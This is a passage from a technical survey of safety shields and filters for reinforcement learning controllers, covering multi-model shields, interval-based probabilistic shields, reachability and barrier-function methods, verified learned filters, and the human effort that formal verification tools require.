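Designers who cannot settle on one model can give the safety layer several. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, start with a set of candidate models, each with its own safety proof. The agent may take only actions that are safe under all of them. After each step, the algorithm discards any model that does not allow the observed outcome.

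Suppose the braking car starts with two candidate models, one with a braking power of 5 m/s² and one with 3 m/s². At first it has to satisfy both, so it needs 21.7 m to hold a speed of 10 m/s. If it then brakes briefly and slows at 5 m/s², the algorithm discards the 3 m/s² model and the car needs only 15 m. Fulton and Platzer also describe a version in which the agent chooses safe actions to distinguish between the models.

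They prove that the system stays safe if one of the candidate models is accurate. Observations never contradict the accurate model, so the algorithm never discards it, and every action the agent takes is safe under it. In a simulated car-following task, an unknown factor changed how strongly the car responded to its controls. The method had no crashes over 1,000 training episodes, compared with 204 for an earlier method by the same authors, and it earned more reward.

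This relaxes the need for one correct model, but the accurate model still has to be in the set. On ice, the car's braking would contradict both candidate models and leave no models in the set. Taken literally, the published algorithm would then permit every action, because it only requires an action to be safe under all the remaining models, and there are none. A product would need a fallback controller for that case, and on ice even full braking might come too late.

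The method also relies on the road surface staying the same. In the car-following test, the unknown factor was constant within each episode. A car that had discarded the wet-road model on a dry stretch would have no protection when it reached a puddle. Fulton and Platzer restore the full set of models between parts of a task, such as an intersection and a pedestrian crossing, but the road surface can also change within one part.

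Candidate models can also cover some uncertainty about perception. When it is unclear whether an obstacle will stand still, move in a straight line or weave, a robot can use a separate model for each case. Fulton and Platzer provide ways to modify models automatically, so designers do not have to write every candidate by hand. One modification, for example, adds a disturbance term to a model and adjusts its controller and proof to match.

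A finite list is a crude way to describe something that varies continuously, like grip. The framework in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) lets a model contain unknown functions with bounds that the controller narrows as data come in. All the safety analysis happens beforehand. For the braking car, the two candidates would become a range of braking powers, and data from driving would gradually rule out parts of it. The initial range still has to contain the true value.

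### Probabilities learned from data

Models that include chance need probabilities as well as equations. Estimating these probabilities by counting how often each outcome occurs can mislead, because ten trials without a crash would give a crash probability of zero.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace each estimate with an interval and compute the shield for the worst probabilities that the intervals allow. If an outcome never occurs in n trials, the upper end of its interval is

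1 − (τ/2)^(1/n),

where τ is the accepted chance that this interval is wrong. All the intervals have to be right together, so τ must be tiny. In a model with 10,000 possible transitions and an overall confidence of 95%, it would be five in a million. Ten trials without a crash would then leave room for a crash probability of 72%, and 20,000 trials for one of about 0.06%.

Unlike the shield in the earlier toy problem, this one also tracks the risk already taken. If the total limit were 10%, a single action with a 10% chance of disaster would reach it, and the shield would then block any further risk.

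No number of trials can show that an outcome never happens. The method therefore needs either a complete list of the possible transitions or a lower bound on the probability of each one. It also needs samples of every action in every state, including the dangerous ones. A physical machine taking one sample every half second would need almost four months to collect 20,000 samples for each of 1,000 state-action pairs, and for some of that time it would be taking the dangerous actions that the shield is meant to prevent. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues sample from a simulator, which is quick and harmless. But the intervals then describe the simulator, and engineers still have to show that it matches the real system.

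The experiments used two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and the game Pacman, with between 10 and 20,000 samples per combination. With too few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the safety requirement. When a shield did exist, the agents met the requirement, whereas shields built from simple frequencies often failed to meet it when samples were scarce. Each safety figure comes from only 15 test episodes, averaged over three training runs, so the experiments provide little evidence about rare failures, and the theorem is better evidence for those.

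Such a shield guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the chance of breaking the specification is at most p, rather than that the system is always safe. The limit p applies to each run, but the remaining 5% is the chance that the learned intervals are wrong, an error that every machine with the same shield would share. If the intervals are wrong, a manufacturer with a thousand such machines loses the guarantee on all of them, not just on 50.

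Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do not require a simulator that can start from any state. Their agent is given the possible transitions but not their probabilities, which are estimated from data the agent gathers while learning its task. By default, the program updates these estimates and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes. They tested this on five simulated problems with 202 to 2,000 states, running each configuration 100 times.

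In a task that involves visiting checkpoints near a gravity well, an unshielded agent's final policy failed in 99.2% of episodes. With the default adaptive shield, the final policy failed in only 3.9%, but the reward fell from about 30 to 8. In another task, the agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a small risk at each of 100 steps. It took the safe road when the shield had a lookahead of 100 steps, but with 75 steps or fewer it took the risky road and failed in 40.1% of episodes. Designers therefore also have to get the lookahead right for each system.

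When the model is learned during training, a cautious shield blocks actions it has too little data on, but the agent can gather that data only by trying them. Brorholt and colleagues resolve this conflict by letting the agent ignore the shield on exploratory steps, which make up 5% of the total. When no action meets the safety threshold, the shield allows those closest in safety to the safest one available. Its default way of estimating intervals also has no statistical guarantee. The method therefore makes training safer but gives no hard guarantee.

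A cautious shield did not always help either. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the agent found an imperfect route early and collected most of its data there. That route came to look safer than less familiar ones, so the shield kept the agent on it. With the default settings, 8.3% of the final policy's episodes were unsafe.

Both learned shields also assume that the agent knows which state it is in, so using a camera would reintroduce the perception problem. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) addresses the two problems together, using a model in which the probabilities are intervals and the agent observes the state only imperfectly.

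## Computing which actions are safe

A conformant model predicts what a machine might do, but engineers still have to turn it into the safety function φ(s,a). For the braking car this took one line of arithmetic, because full braking is always the best escape and the distance it needs has a simple formula. Most machines have no single escape that is best in every state, so a computer has to search for the best escape from each one. The number of states grows very quickly with the number of variables in the model.

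### Searching a finite model

A shield in the narrow sense comes from a safety game. The controller picks an action, and the environment picks the worst outcome that the model allows. Engineers supply a finite list of states, the actions available in each, the possible outcomes of each action, and the forbidden states. The algorithm then works backwards:

1. It marks every forbidden state.
2. It marks every state in which each action has at least one possible outcome that already carries a mark.
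3. It repeats the second step until no new marks appear.

The states that remain unmarked form the largest control-invariant set in the model. The shield permits an action if every state it could lead to is unmarked.

The braking car fits a finite model exactly if it may only hold its speed or brake at 5 m/s². Starting from 10 m/s, its speed is always a multiple of 2.5 m/s, and it covers a whole number of 0.625 m cells in each half second. The algorithm starts by marking all collisions. For a car at 10 m/s, the first pass then marks every gap below 4.375 m, where even braking leads to a collision within half a second. The next three passes raise this limit to 7.5 m, 9.375 m and 10 m, and a fifth changes nothing. The final limit is the stopping distance v²/(2B), which the algorithm finds without being given the formula.

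Most machines have continuous states, so engineers have to divide each variable into steps. The table shows what happens with 100 steps per variable.

| Variables | Example | Grid cells | Memory at one byte per cell | Time for one pass at a billion cells per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Braking car | 10⁴ | 10 kB | 0.01 ms |
| 4 | Spacecraft docking in a plane | 10⁸ | 100 MB | 0.1 s |
| 6 | Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 10¹² | 1 TB | 17 minutes |
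| 10 | Quadrotor flying freely | 10²⁰ | 100 million TB | 3,200 years |

Ten steps per variable would cut the last row to 10¹⁰ cells, which is manageable. But the shield must treat each cell as if the machine were in the worst state inside it, so a coarse grid forbids many safe actions. An abstraction that drops irrelevant variables helps more, if the designers can find one. Krasowski and colleagues consider shields built from temporal logic practical only for small discrete state spaces. They add that the computation needed for checking also grows exponentially with the length of the formula.

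Hamilton-Jacobi reachability carries out the same backward search for continuous dynamics, but gives each state a number instead of a mark. Let m(x) be the safety margin in state x, such as the distance to an obstacle. The value V(x) is the smallest margin the system will ever have if the controller acts as well as possible and the disturbances are as bad as possible. In discrete time it satisfies

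V(x) = min{ m(x), max_u min_d V(f(x,u,d)) },

where u is the action, d the disturbance and f(x,u,d) the next state. A program starts with V = m and applies the equation at every grid point until the values settle. The system can stay safe from x exactly when V(x) is at least zero.

For the braking car at a gap of 16 m and a speed of 10 m/s, V is 6 m, the gap left after full braking. Holding speed for half a second would lower V to 1 m, and accelerating at 2 m/s² for the same time would lower it to −1.35 m, so the layer permits holding speed and blocks accelerating.

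Apart from grid error, this method finds the largest possible safe set, and it can handle forbidden regions of any shape. But its need for a grid limits the number of state variables it can handle. Krasowski and colleagues put the practical limit at four, and Oh and colleagues put it at six. The difference between these estimates is a factor of 10,000 in the number of cells, but even six variables are far too few for a freely flying quadrotor.

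### Methods that avoid the grid

Set-based reachability, which the model racing car's shield used, needs no grid. To check a proposed action and a plan for what to do afterwards, a program computes a simple shape for each time step that encloses every state the system could be in at that step. It verifies the action if no shape touches a forbidden region and the last one lies inside a set known to be safe.

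Suppose the braking car measures a gap of 16 m, accurate to 0.5 m, and a speed of 10 m/s, accurate to 0.1 m/s. After it holds its speed for half a second, the gap is between 10.45 and 11.55 m and the speed is still between 9.9 and 10.1 m/s. At 10.1 m/s the car needs 10.2 m to stop, which is less than the smallest possible gap, so holding speed is safe.

A box in ten dimensions takes only 20 numbers to describe. Many tools use zonotopes, which consist of a centre c and a set of line segments, stored as the columns of a matrix G, along which the state may vary. Krasowski and colleagues described the safe set in their benchmark by linear inequalities, Cs ≤ q, and verified an action if the zonotope of possible next states satisfied

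Cc + |CG|·1 ≤ q,

where the bars take the absolute value of every entry and 1 is a column of ones. The second term is the furthest that the line segments can push the state towards each wall of the safe set.

For most kinds of shape, the amount of computation grows only polynomially with the number of variables. But the shapes are always somewhat too large, and the excess tends to build up, so after many steps a shape may touch an obstacle that no real trajectory could reach. The method also can't represent arbitrary sets. In the benchmark, the algorithm that computed the control-invariant set could handle systems with many variables, but converting its result into the inequalities Cs ≤ q came to require too much computation.

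Control barrier functions, which the humanoid's filter used, avoid predicting far ahead. They apply to systems in which the action enters linearly, ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u. For such a system, the filter's rule dh/dt ≥ −α·h becomes

∇h(x)ᵀ( f(x) + g(x)u ) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

The first term is the rate at which h changes, and α can now be any increasing function that is zero at zero. The function h is valid only if every state in the safe set has an available action u that satisfies this condition. Once the layer has measured x, the condition is a linear inequality in u, so finding the nearest permitted action is quick.

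The difficulty lies in finding h. For the braking car, the gap itself would not work. It shrinks at the rate v whatever acceleration the policy chooses, so the rule would not restrict the action at all. The gap minus the stopping distance does work, and gives

a ≤ B(α·h/v − 1).

When the gap is 16 m and the car is moving at 10 m/s, h is 6 m. If α is 1 per second, the car has to brake at 2 m/s² or more, although it could safely hold its speed. If α is 2 per second, the car may accelerate at up to 1 m/s², but doing so for half a second would require a gap of 16.15 m, more than the 16 m available. A safety layer that acts at intervals therefore needs an extra margin or a faster control rate.

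Krasowski and colleagues warn that finding a barrier function is not trivial, especially when obstacles move, and that constructing one automatically can take time exponential in the number of variables. Designing the safety layer can therefore run into the same exponential growth as grid methods, even though the finished layer runs quickly.

Theorem proving works with symbols instead of numbers. An engineer writes the model as a loop in which the controller chooses an acceleration, and then the equations of motion run for up to T seconds. The proof depends on an invariant, a statement that is true at the start of every pass through the loop. For the car, the invariant is v² ≤ 2B·g, where g is the gap. A proof checker confirms that the starting state satisfies the invariant, that each pass preserves it, and that a car satisfying it has not hit anything.

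The result is a formula that covers every speed, gap and braking power, so a layer can evaluate it almost instantly. But someone has to find the invariant, which may be as hard as finding a barrier function if the machine is complicated. In the main comparison of methods by Krasowski and colleagues, the papers that used theorem proving dealt only with car-following and grid worlds.

### When the machine or task changes

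If a heavy load weakens the car's braking, an engineer with a symbolic formula changes one number. If the program instead stores V as a table, almost every entry for a moving car becomes wrong, and the program has to recompute the table. A heavier payload makes a drone climb and stop more slowly, and a weaker motor limits its thrust, so either change can make a recoverable state unrecoverable.

A new task requires recomputing which actions are safe only if it changes what counts as failure, for example by making a drone fly under a lower ceiling.

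Designers can compute one table for the heaviest payload, but it restricts an empty drone more than necessary. They can instead treat the payload as another variable, but at 100 steps per variable, this increases a six-variable grid from 10¹² to 10¹⁴ cells. Set-based methods that run on board don't use such a table, but they still need new disturbance bounds and often a new set of states where their predictions can safely end.

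### Running the layer in real time

If the layer tests every action on a list, the time for each decision grows in proportion to the number of actions. Testing only the proposed action and keeping a fallback ready takes the same time however many actions there are.

*Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a shield with 1,000 temporal logic formulas slowed computation in two simulated navigation tasks. In the first task, computation took 31 to 40 times as long with the shield as without it, although the shield changed only 5% to 11% of the actions. In the second, it took 4.4 to 4.8 times as long. The baseline is a neural network alone, which is very fast, so these ratios do not show whether a robot would miss its deadlines.

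To reduce computation, Corsi and colleagues verify the trained policy in advance and switch the shield off wherever the policy is provably safe. They could not switch it off everywhere, because the verification tool found unsafe behaviour in all of their five best policies for the first task, even though these policies had no collisions in 100 random trials.

Verification took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per policy on a computing cluster and cut the slowdown in the first task to a factor of 13 to 22. In the second task the slowdown fell to a factor of 1.5 to 3.6, but the guarantee was only probabilistic because the method relied on sampling alone. The approach also helps little during training, because the map of safe regions applies to one network and would become outdated as that network learned.

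Layers that use action projection also need a backup for numerical errors, because projection often puts the system on the edge of the safe set, where a rounding error can push it outside. Krasowski and colleagues had to reuse an earlier solution or switch to a fallback controller.

Choosing an action at the edge of the safe set can also leave few safe actions for the next decision. When the layer corrects the braking car's acceleration from 2 to 0.87 m/s², the car's only verified action half a second later is to brake at the full 5 m/s². Krasowski and colleagues saw the set of safe actions shrink quickly when an agent made several unsafe proposals in a row. They suggest projecting to a point inside the set and learning from experience how far inside it should be.

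### How corrections affect learning

The benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues compares replacement, projection and masking fairly cleanly, because all three used the same control-invariant set. Most of its evidence comes from the planar quadrotor, which has six state variables and had to hover near a fixed point despite random disturbances. The pendulum task was too easy to separate the methods clearly.

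Replacement, which here used a random verified action, earned the most reward on average and intervened much less often than projection. The unprotected algorithms still sometimes broke the safety rule after training converged. When Krasowski and colleagues added a penalty for unsafe proposals, both replacement and projection earned more than the unprotected average. Safety therefore did not reduce reward here, perhaps because the task was to stay near a point well inside the safe set. A racing task, where the best line runs close to the wall, would be a harder test.

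Learning from the corrected action instead of the proposed one helped with projection but hurt with replacement. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that this is because replacement changes the action more than projection does, often to one that the policy would rarely have chosen. The harm was clearest with proximal policy optimisation, which is designed for data from the current policy.

They advise against projection unless the designer already has a barrier function or a predictive controller. They base this advice on two stabilisation tasks and say that stronger claims need more research.

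Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter does not reduce long-run performance. Their argument is that an agent behind such a filter can do everything a safe agent could do and nothing else, so the best possible return is the same for both. If training brings the policy within ε of the best return in the filtered environment, then the policy and filter together achieve a return within ε of the best safe policy's.

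The proof assumes that the system starts in the largest control-invariant set, that its dynamics and rewards do not change over time, and that the rewards are bounded. It gives no estimate of how long training will take. In the experiments, the valid filter sped up learning considerably on a task that rewarded driving fast in a circle near a wall, probably because the agent spent less time exploring crashes. The filter helped less when the robot had to reach a goal, since the direct route was often clear.

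A perfect filter also requires the largest control-invariant set. The test environments have more than 40 observed variables, far too many to compute the set on a grid, so Oh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to approximate the safe set and a fallback policy. Because of this approximation, even their valid filter may have blocked some safe actions, and the experiments do not show how much a cruder filter would reduce performance.

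### A learned backup policy

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, give some figures on that cost, and also reach ten state variables without a grid. Their method, PS2-RL, never computes the whole safe set. At each decision it checks only whether the system could still get back to a small region that engineers have already proved safe. The steps are as follows:

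1. Engineers choose a resting condition, such as driving straight along the middle of a lane. They prove that a simple linear controller can keep the system inside a small base set around it.
2. Reinforcement learning trains a backup policy to reach the base set. The return is βᴺ if it arrives safely after N steps and zero if it fails, with β slightly below 1, so faster recoveries score higher.
3. At each decision, a program simulates the backup policy from the current state for a fixed time. It also works out how changes in the current action would affect the safety margin at each point along the simulated path.
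4. These calculations give linear limits on the action, and a projection layer finds the permitted action closest to the one that the task policy proposed.

The recoverable set contains every state from which the backup policy reaches the base set in time without breaking the safety rule. The backup is a neural network that nobody has to verify, because bad training makes the recoverable set smaller but the system can still return safely from every state left in it. The guarantee also holds when the task policy is untrained, so it covers that policy's training as well as its use.

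Yun and colleagues tested the method on two simulated machines, each with a target path designed to leave the safe region. The first, a unicycle model of a vehicle with three state variables, had to stay within 1.8 m of the centre of its lane while following a curve that reached 2.5 m from the centre. The second, a quadrotor with ten state variables, had to stay below a 3 m ceiling while following a vertical loop that rose half a metre above it. The table gives typical tracking errors for ten training runs, each tested on 1,000 episodes.

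| Method | Vehicle: safe episodes | Vehicle: sideways error | Quadrotor: safe episodes | Quadrotor: position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL with learned backup | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |
| PS2-RL with hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
| Control barrier function | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
| Switching fully to a backup when needed | 97.8% | 0.68 m | 100% | 1.99 m |
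| Large penalty, no filter | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Small penalty, no filter | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |

The curve goes outside the lane, so no safe vehicle could have had an error of zero. Even one that followed the curve perfectly inside the lane and stayed on the edge of the lane elsewhere would have an error of about 0.35 m over a full cycle. The learned backup came reasonably close to that.

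The first two rows show the disadvantage of a smaller safe set most directly, since they differ only in the backup. For the quadrotor, the learned backup could recover from 84% of the states relevant to the task, and the hand-designed one from 60%. Near the ceiling, the figures were 69% and 36%. The vehicle has few enough variables for Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, so Yun and colleagues could compare its recoverable set with the largest possible one. With a longer simulation time, the recoverable set covered 98% of the largest one in the cross-section they examined.

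The barrier function kept the quadrotor safe, but the drone followed the loop poorly, for a reason a designer might easily miss. Thrust affects the drone's height more directly than rotation does, and the standard form of the condition restricted only thrust, so the filter could not tilt the drone to avoid the ceiling.

Training with the layer in place also mattered. When Yun and colleagues removed the layer from the trained quadrotor policy, no episode was safe. Adding the layer only after training made every episode safe, but tracking was 41% to 45% worse. These results fit the theorem of Oh and colleagues, which requires the filter in both training and use. They also suggest that the poor results for projection in the earlier benchmark do not apply to every design. PS2-RL passes the learning signal through the projection, so the policy can learn how the layer will change its actions.

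The computation needed for the simulation's most demanding general step grows with the cube of the number of state variables. Going from three variables to ten multiplies it by about 37, whereas a grid with 100 steps per variable would grow by a factor of 10¹⁴. On one graphics processor, a decision took 0.34 ms for the vehicle and 0.62 ms for the quadrotor. Training took 40 minutes for the quadrotor's backup and almost 13 hours for its task policy.

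Changing the safety rule still meant redoing much of this work. When Yun and colleagues added two walls to the quadrotor's ceiling, the number of inequalities in each decision rose from 110 to 312. They had to retrain both policies, which took about 15 hours of computing, and each decision then took 0.82 ms. These computing times are short, but someone also had to design a new base set and prove it valid.

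PS2-RL's guarantee requires a known, deterministic model in which the action enters linearly. The system must start in the recoverable set, and the layer must check often enough for the proof to cover the time between decisions. The proof does not account for wind, worn motors or sensor error, so a gust could push a real drone off its predicted backup path and through the ceiling. Yun and colleagues think a differentiable simulator could replace the model's equations, but they leave this for future work, along with uncertain dynamics, camera-based constraints and hardware tests. PS2-RL therefore greatly reduces the computation needed to find safe actions for an exact model, but it does not yet work with the conformant models that real machines need.

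### Learned filters checked afterwards

Engineers can also train a neural network to act as the safety function and verify it after training. Verifying networks is still hard, even for small systems. In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues worked on a policy, rather than a safety layer, for docking one spacecraft with another. The model has just four state variables, two for position and two for velocity.

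To make verification practical, the researchers cut the largest starting distance from 150 m to 5 m and each hidden layer of the network from 256 units to 20. They also replaced the circular docking area with a square and approximated the speed limit with straight lines. They could then prove that the spacecraft would eventually dock, but several other methods based on reachability failed on the same problem.

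Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks*, verified a filter itself. Their network takes a state x and an action u and gives a danger score Q(x,u), with zero or less meaning safe. The filter is valid if two conditions hold whenever Q(x,u) ≤ 0:

- the state x satisfies the safety specification;
- the next state f(x,u) has an action u′ with Q(f(x,u),u′) ≤ 0.

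These conditions serve the same purpose as those in the induction argument for safety layers. An optimisation program searches all states and actions for a counterexample. If it finds one, Li and colleagues train the network further on it and search again.

A network can pass this test by classifying nothing as safe, because an empty set contains no counterexamples. The ordinary network used for comparison produced an empty verified set in all four test systems. The proposed network processes the state separately from a combination of state and action, then multiplies the results to capture how an action's effect depends on the state. On a scale where an empty set scores zero, its sets scored between 0.65 and 0.78 before the final verification, which still lowered the scores to between 0.47 and 0.69. For the simplest system, a mass moving along a line, the verified set was also visibly smaller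 than the exact one.

Li and colleagues call the filter model-free, but it is model-free only at run time. Verifying it requires the dynamics f, which must be known and deterministic. The test systems were also small: the moving mass, a two-dimensional version of it, a unicycle and a two-joint robot arm, each with at most six state and action variables combined.

Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, give their filter a structure that should be easier to verify. They start from a predictive safety filter, which plans a short sequence of actions at each decision. The plan must respect the safety limits and end in a safe set, and its first action should be as close as possible to the proposed action. For a linear system, finding this plan means solving a quadratic program, a standard optimisation problem, with constraints derived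 from the model. Yin and colleagues instead learn the constraints by reinforcement learning and run only a fixed number of solver steps, such as ten.

This makes the filter fast. On a cart that balances a pole, it used about 60,000 arithmetic operations per decision, compared with 2.2 million for a conventional predictive filter. Each setting was tested for 100 episodes with noise added to the proposed actions. At the highest noise level, the learned filter had no violations, while an ordinary neural network filter broke the limits in up to 9.6% of steps. The conventional filter failed completely because its solver reported that the problem had no solution.

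That last comparison is weaker evidence against conventional filters than it seems. For the cart, which is a nonlinear system, the conventional filter used a linear approximation. It also failed on a simple linear system for which its model was apparently exact. With an exact model and a suitable final set, a predictive filter that starts with a safe plan can always continue that plan, so this failure probably came from how the filter was set up or from numerical error.

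Yin and colleagues also provide a test for proving their filter safe. It searches for the state and proposed action that would push the system furthest outside a given set after one step. If the system stays inside the set in this worst case, the filter is safe indefinitely. The exact problem is hard to solve, so they propose an approximation that can confirm a filter is safe but may fail to do so even when it is. The theorem covers only linear systems with known dynamics, and it assumes the solver runs until it converges, not for just ten steps.

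The paper reports no computed certificate for any of its test systems, and the theorem would not cover the cart with the pole, which is nonlinear. The absence of violations in the tests therefore does not prove that the filter is safe. There was also no guarantee while the filter was learning, because it learned the safety limits by receiving penalties for breaking them.

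## The expertise and labour each system takes, and how tools reduce them

A safety layer takes human labour as well as computing time. Depending on the method, someone has to design a base set, find an invariant, choose disturbance bounds or write a finite model. Figures in person-months for learning controllers are hard to find, so most of the evidence about labour comes from people who verify ordinary software.

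### What practitioners say about the cost

Deductive verification means proving that a program meets its formal specification. Engineers either build the proof in a proof assistant, which checks every step, or annotate the code and let an automated tool search for the proof. For *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025) interviewed 30 people about their experience with it and analysed 29 of the interviews. Most interviewees worked in universities or the public sector, but 27 of the 30 interviews covered projects in companies or with industrial partners.

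Nineteen of the 29 said verification takes a lot of expertise, and 12 mentioned a steep learning curve. Ten brought up the balance of costs and benefits, and one of them called verification "ridiculously expensive". Twenty-two said the usefulness of verification depends on how critical the software is. These were open conversations, so the counts include only people who raised a point, and others might have agreed if asked. Seventeen of the 30 also help develop tools they use, which gives them reasons to think well of verification and makes their complaints about its cost more convincing.

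One interviewee found the specification harder than the proof, calling "transcribing the user intent" into a specification the bottleneck. Twelve described the work of updating proofs as code changes, and eight complained of unstable proofs, which can break after a tiny edit. Brugger and colleagues conclude that verification suits critical components that rarely change.

A safety layer fits that description better than most software, because it is small and critical and can stay the same when engineers retrain the policy. But a change to the machine can invalidate the proof even if nobody has edited the code. Eight interviewees also described trouble where verified code meets unverified code, because the proof relies on unchecked assumptions about the unverified code. A safety layer's proof also relies on assumptions about the sensors, motors and road.

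An older survey suggests that skills and tools were bigger obstacles than price. In *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, Garavel and colleagues (2020) asked 130 experts what limited the use of formal methods in industry, allowing several answers. About 72% chose engineers' lack of training, 67% the limitations and poor maintenance of academic tools, and 64% the steep learning curve. Only 27% chose high cost with no immediate benefit. 59% expected a return on investment in the medium and long term, and 15% expected one immediately. Most respondents were specialists judging their own field, and they answered before language models could write useful proofs.

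Two thirds of the experts in the survey agreed that academic researchers put too little effort into making tools usable and robust, which helps explain why the tools were poor. Many commented that universities reward new results and give little credit or money for maintaining software. University groups wrote much of the software for safety layers, so a company that adopts it may have to maintain it itself.

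Users of the commercial tool Verum Dezyne had a better experience. Dezyne is a language for embedded software, the programs inside machines such as medical scanners. Its tools automatically check a design for faults such as deadlocks, then generate C or C++ code. For *Reality Check on Formal Methods in Industry* (2025), Chiari, Camilli and colleagues interviewed seven engineers from companies that use Dezyne, including ASML and Philips. The engineers reported spending less effort finding defects and seeing only minor changes to development and operation. Most of the changes came in the design phase. Four of the seven thought the approach scaled well, and one described splitting designs into parts that the tool could verify in minutes.

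The engineers still found the language hard to learn and complex algorithms hard to express in it. The sample is probably favourable, because Verum's management selected the candidates and one of the study's authors works at Verum. The study is reasonable evidence that formal methods can become part of a company's routine work, but weak evidence of how often this happens.

It is also unclear how much of this would carry over to a learning controller. Chiari and colleagues illustrate Dezyne with a cruise control. The tool proves within seconds that the throttle control is never active while the driver is using the pedals. This proof concerns the order of events in software. It contains no equations for how quickly the car slows down, which a layer that keeps a car from hitting an obstacle needs. The engineers also have to make sure themselves that the throttle and pedal components behave as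 their interfaces specify.

KeYmaera X is closer to what such a layer requires. It is a theorem prover for systems in which software decisions alternate with continuous motion, and researchers have used it to derive safety monitors for learning agents. Its default procedure proves many simpler problems automatically, but harder ones need a user to choose the proof steps. According to *Chemical Case Studies in KeYmaera X* (Bohrer, 2022), user effort "can vary greatly between proofs". The person-months spent on one controller would therefore be a poor guide to the effort needed for the next.

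### What TempestPy does and what it leaves to the user

Pranger and Könighofer attribute the limited use of shielding to a lack of convenient tools, so they wrote TempestPy. Their older program, Tempest, could already compute shields, but users had to run it from a command line, read its output table and write their own code to connect it to a learning program. TempestPy does this work from Python, the language that most reinforcement learning researchers use.

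A user who wanted a shield for the braking car would write four things:

1. A finite model in PRISM, a language for systems with discrete states and chance. If the car can only hold its speed or brake at 5 m/s², the model needs a speed level k from 0 to 4, in steps of 2.5 m/s, and a gap counted in cells of 0.625 m. Holding speed for half a second uses up 2k cells. Braking uses up 2k − 1 cells and lowers k by one.
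2. A property, such as the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching a collision.
3. A risk threshold, which can be zero here because the model involves no chance.
4. A translation function, a piece of Python that turns the car's measurements into a state of the model.

With gaps of up to 100 m, this model has about 800 states. TempestPy computes the risk of every action in every state once, before training, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. During training, the tool can mask actions whose risk is above the threshold, or let the agent choose freely and replace any such action it picks. Masking requires a learning algorithm that accepts masks. Replacement works with any algorithm, but it may bias learning, and the user has to supply a rule for picking the substitute. If every action in a state is above the threshold, masking permits the least risky ones, so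 the tool can't guarantee that the risk stays within the threshold from every starting state.

The translation function takes only a few lines, but a mistake in it can break the guarantee. It should round the gap down to a whole number of cells. If the programmer rounds to the nearest cell instead, a measured gap of 14.8 m becomes 24 cells, or 15 m, which is just enough for the shield to let the car hold 10 m/s. Half a second later the car has 9.8 m left and needs 10 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 1.4 m/s. TempestPy's calculations would still be correct, because the rounding happens outside the model.

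Writing the model takes more skill. Pranger and Könighofer call it "a formidable challenge" because the writer must know the PRISM language and judge which details matter for safety. They automate this step only for MiniGridSafe, their own collection of small grid worlds, which can have slippery tiles, controls that sometimes repeat an action, and other agents that patrol or give chase. One command generates the PRISM model from the environment's own definition, so no translation function is needed.

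In one of these worlds, an agent crosses slippery tiles near lava, with a 10% chance of slipping north or south. With thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, shielded agents earned high rewards early and fell into the lava only a few times. The unshielded agent also learned the task but fell in throughout training. In another world, an agent had to avoid a patrolling opponent. With a threshold of zero and an opponent modelled as hostile, the shielded agent soon learned to reach its goal, while the unshielded one kept getting caught. Each result is an average of five training runs.

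These experiments show that the software works, but they do not measure how many hours it saves. For a researcher working with grid worlds, it probably removes most of the work, because a grid world is a program with exact rules and can be translated into a model automatically. An engineer with a real robot saves the time spent connecting programs but still has to write the model, because a physical setting such as a warehouse floor has no source code to translate. Pranger and Könighofer plan to add translations for Isaac Lab, a robot simulator, but the resulting models would describe the simulator, and someone would still have to compare the simulator with the robot. TempestPy also lists every state individually, which limits it to small models.

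### One proof for a family of machines

Engineers can also save labour by proving something once and reusing the proof. The formula for the braking car can be reused because it holds for any braking power B, but someone has to know B to apply it. The framework in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* lets a proof include quantities that nobody knows in advance, and bounds on them that the machine tightens as it runs.

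One of its examples is a train that must stop before a fixed point. When the driver commands an acceleration u, the train actually accelerates at θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. If the train's full braking command is B, the shield can rely on a deceleration of

θ_low·B − φ_high,

where θ_low is the lowest value that θ might still have and φ_high is the highest value that φ might still have. Suppose B is 5 m/s², θ is at least 0.6 and φ is at most 0.5 m/s². The shield can then count on 2.5 m/s², and stopping from 10 m/s takes 20 m. If measurements raise the lower bound on θ to 0.9 and reduce the upper bound on φ to 0.1 m/s², the guaranteed deceleration becomes 4.4 m/s² and the stopping distance falls to 11.4 m. Nobody has to redo the proof, because it covers all values of the bounds that satisfy its assumptions. It also requires that tighter bounds only ever enlarge the set of safe states,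 so learning something new can never leave the train in a state from which it cannot stop.

The unknown quantity can also vary from place to place. For a track of unknown slope, the designer states only the range of the slope's effect on the train and how fast that effect can change per metre. A measurement at one spot then gives a tight bound on the effect there, and the bound loosens as the train moves away.

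Measurements are noisy, so any bound based on them could be wrong, and the safety guarantee is therefore probabilistic. The framework sets a safety budget, which caps the total probability of error, and each statistical estimate uses up part of it. When the budget runs out, the bounds stop improving but the shield keeps working. A learned policy may decide which measurements to combine and when, but it must do so without access to their values, because selecting favourable ones would invalidate the statistics. Three of the four case studies allowed an error probability of 10⁻⁷ per episode, which adds up to a risk of at most 0.1% over 10,000 episodes.

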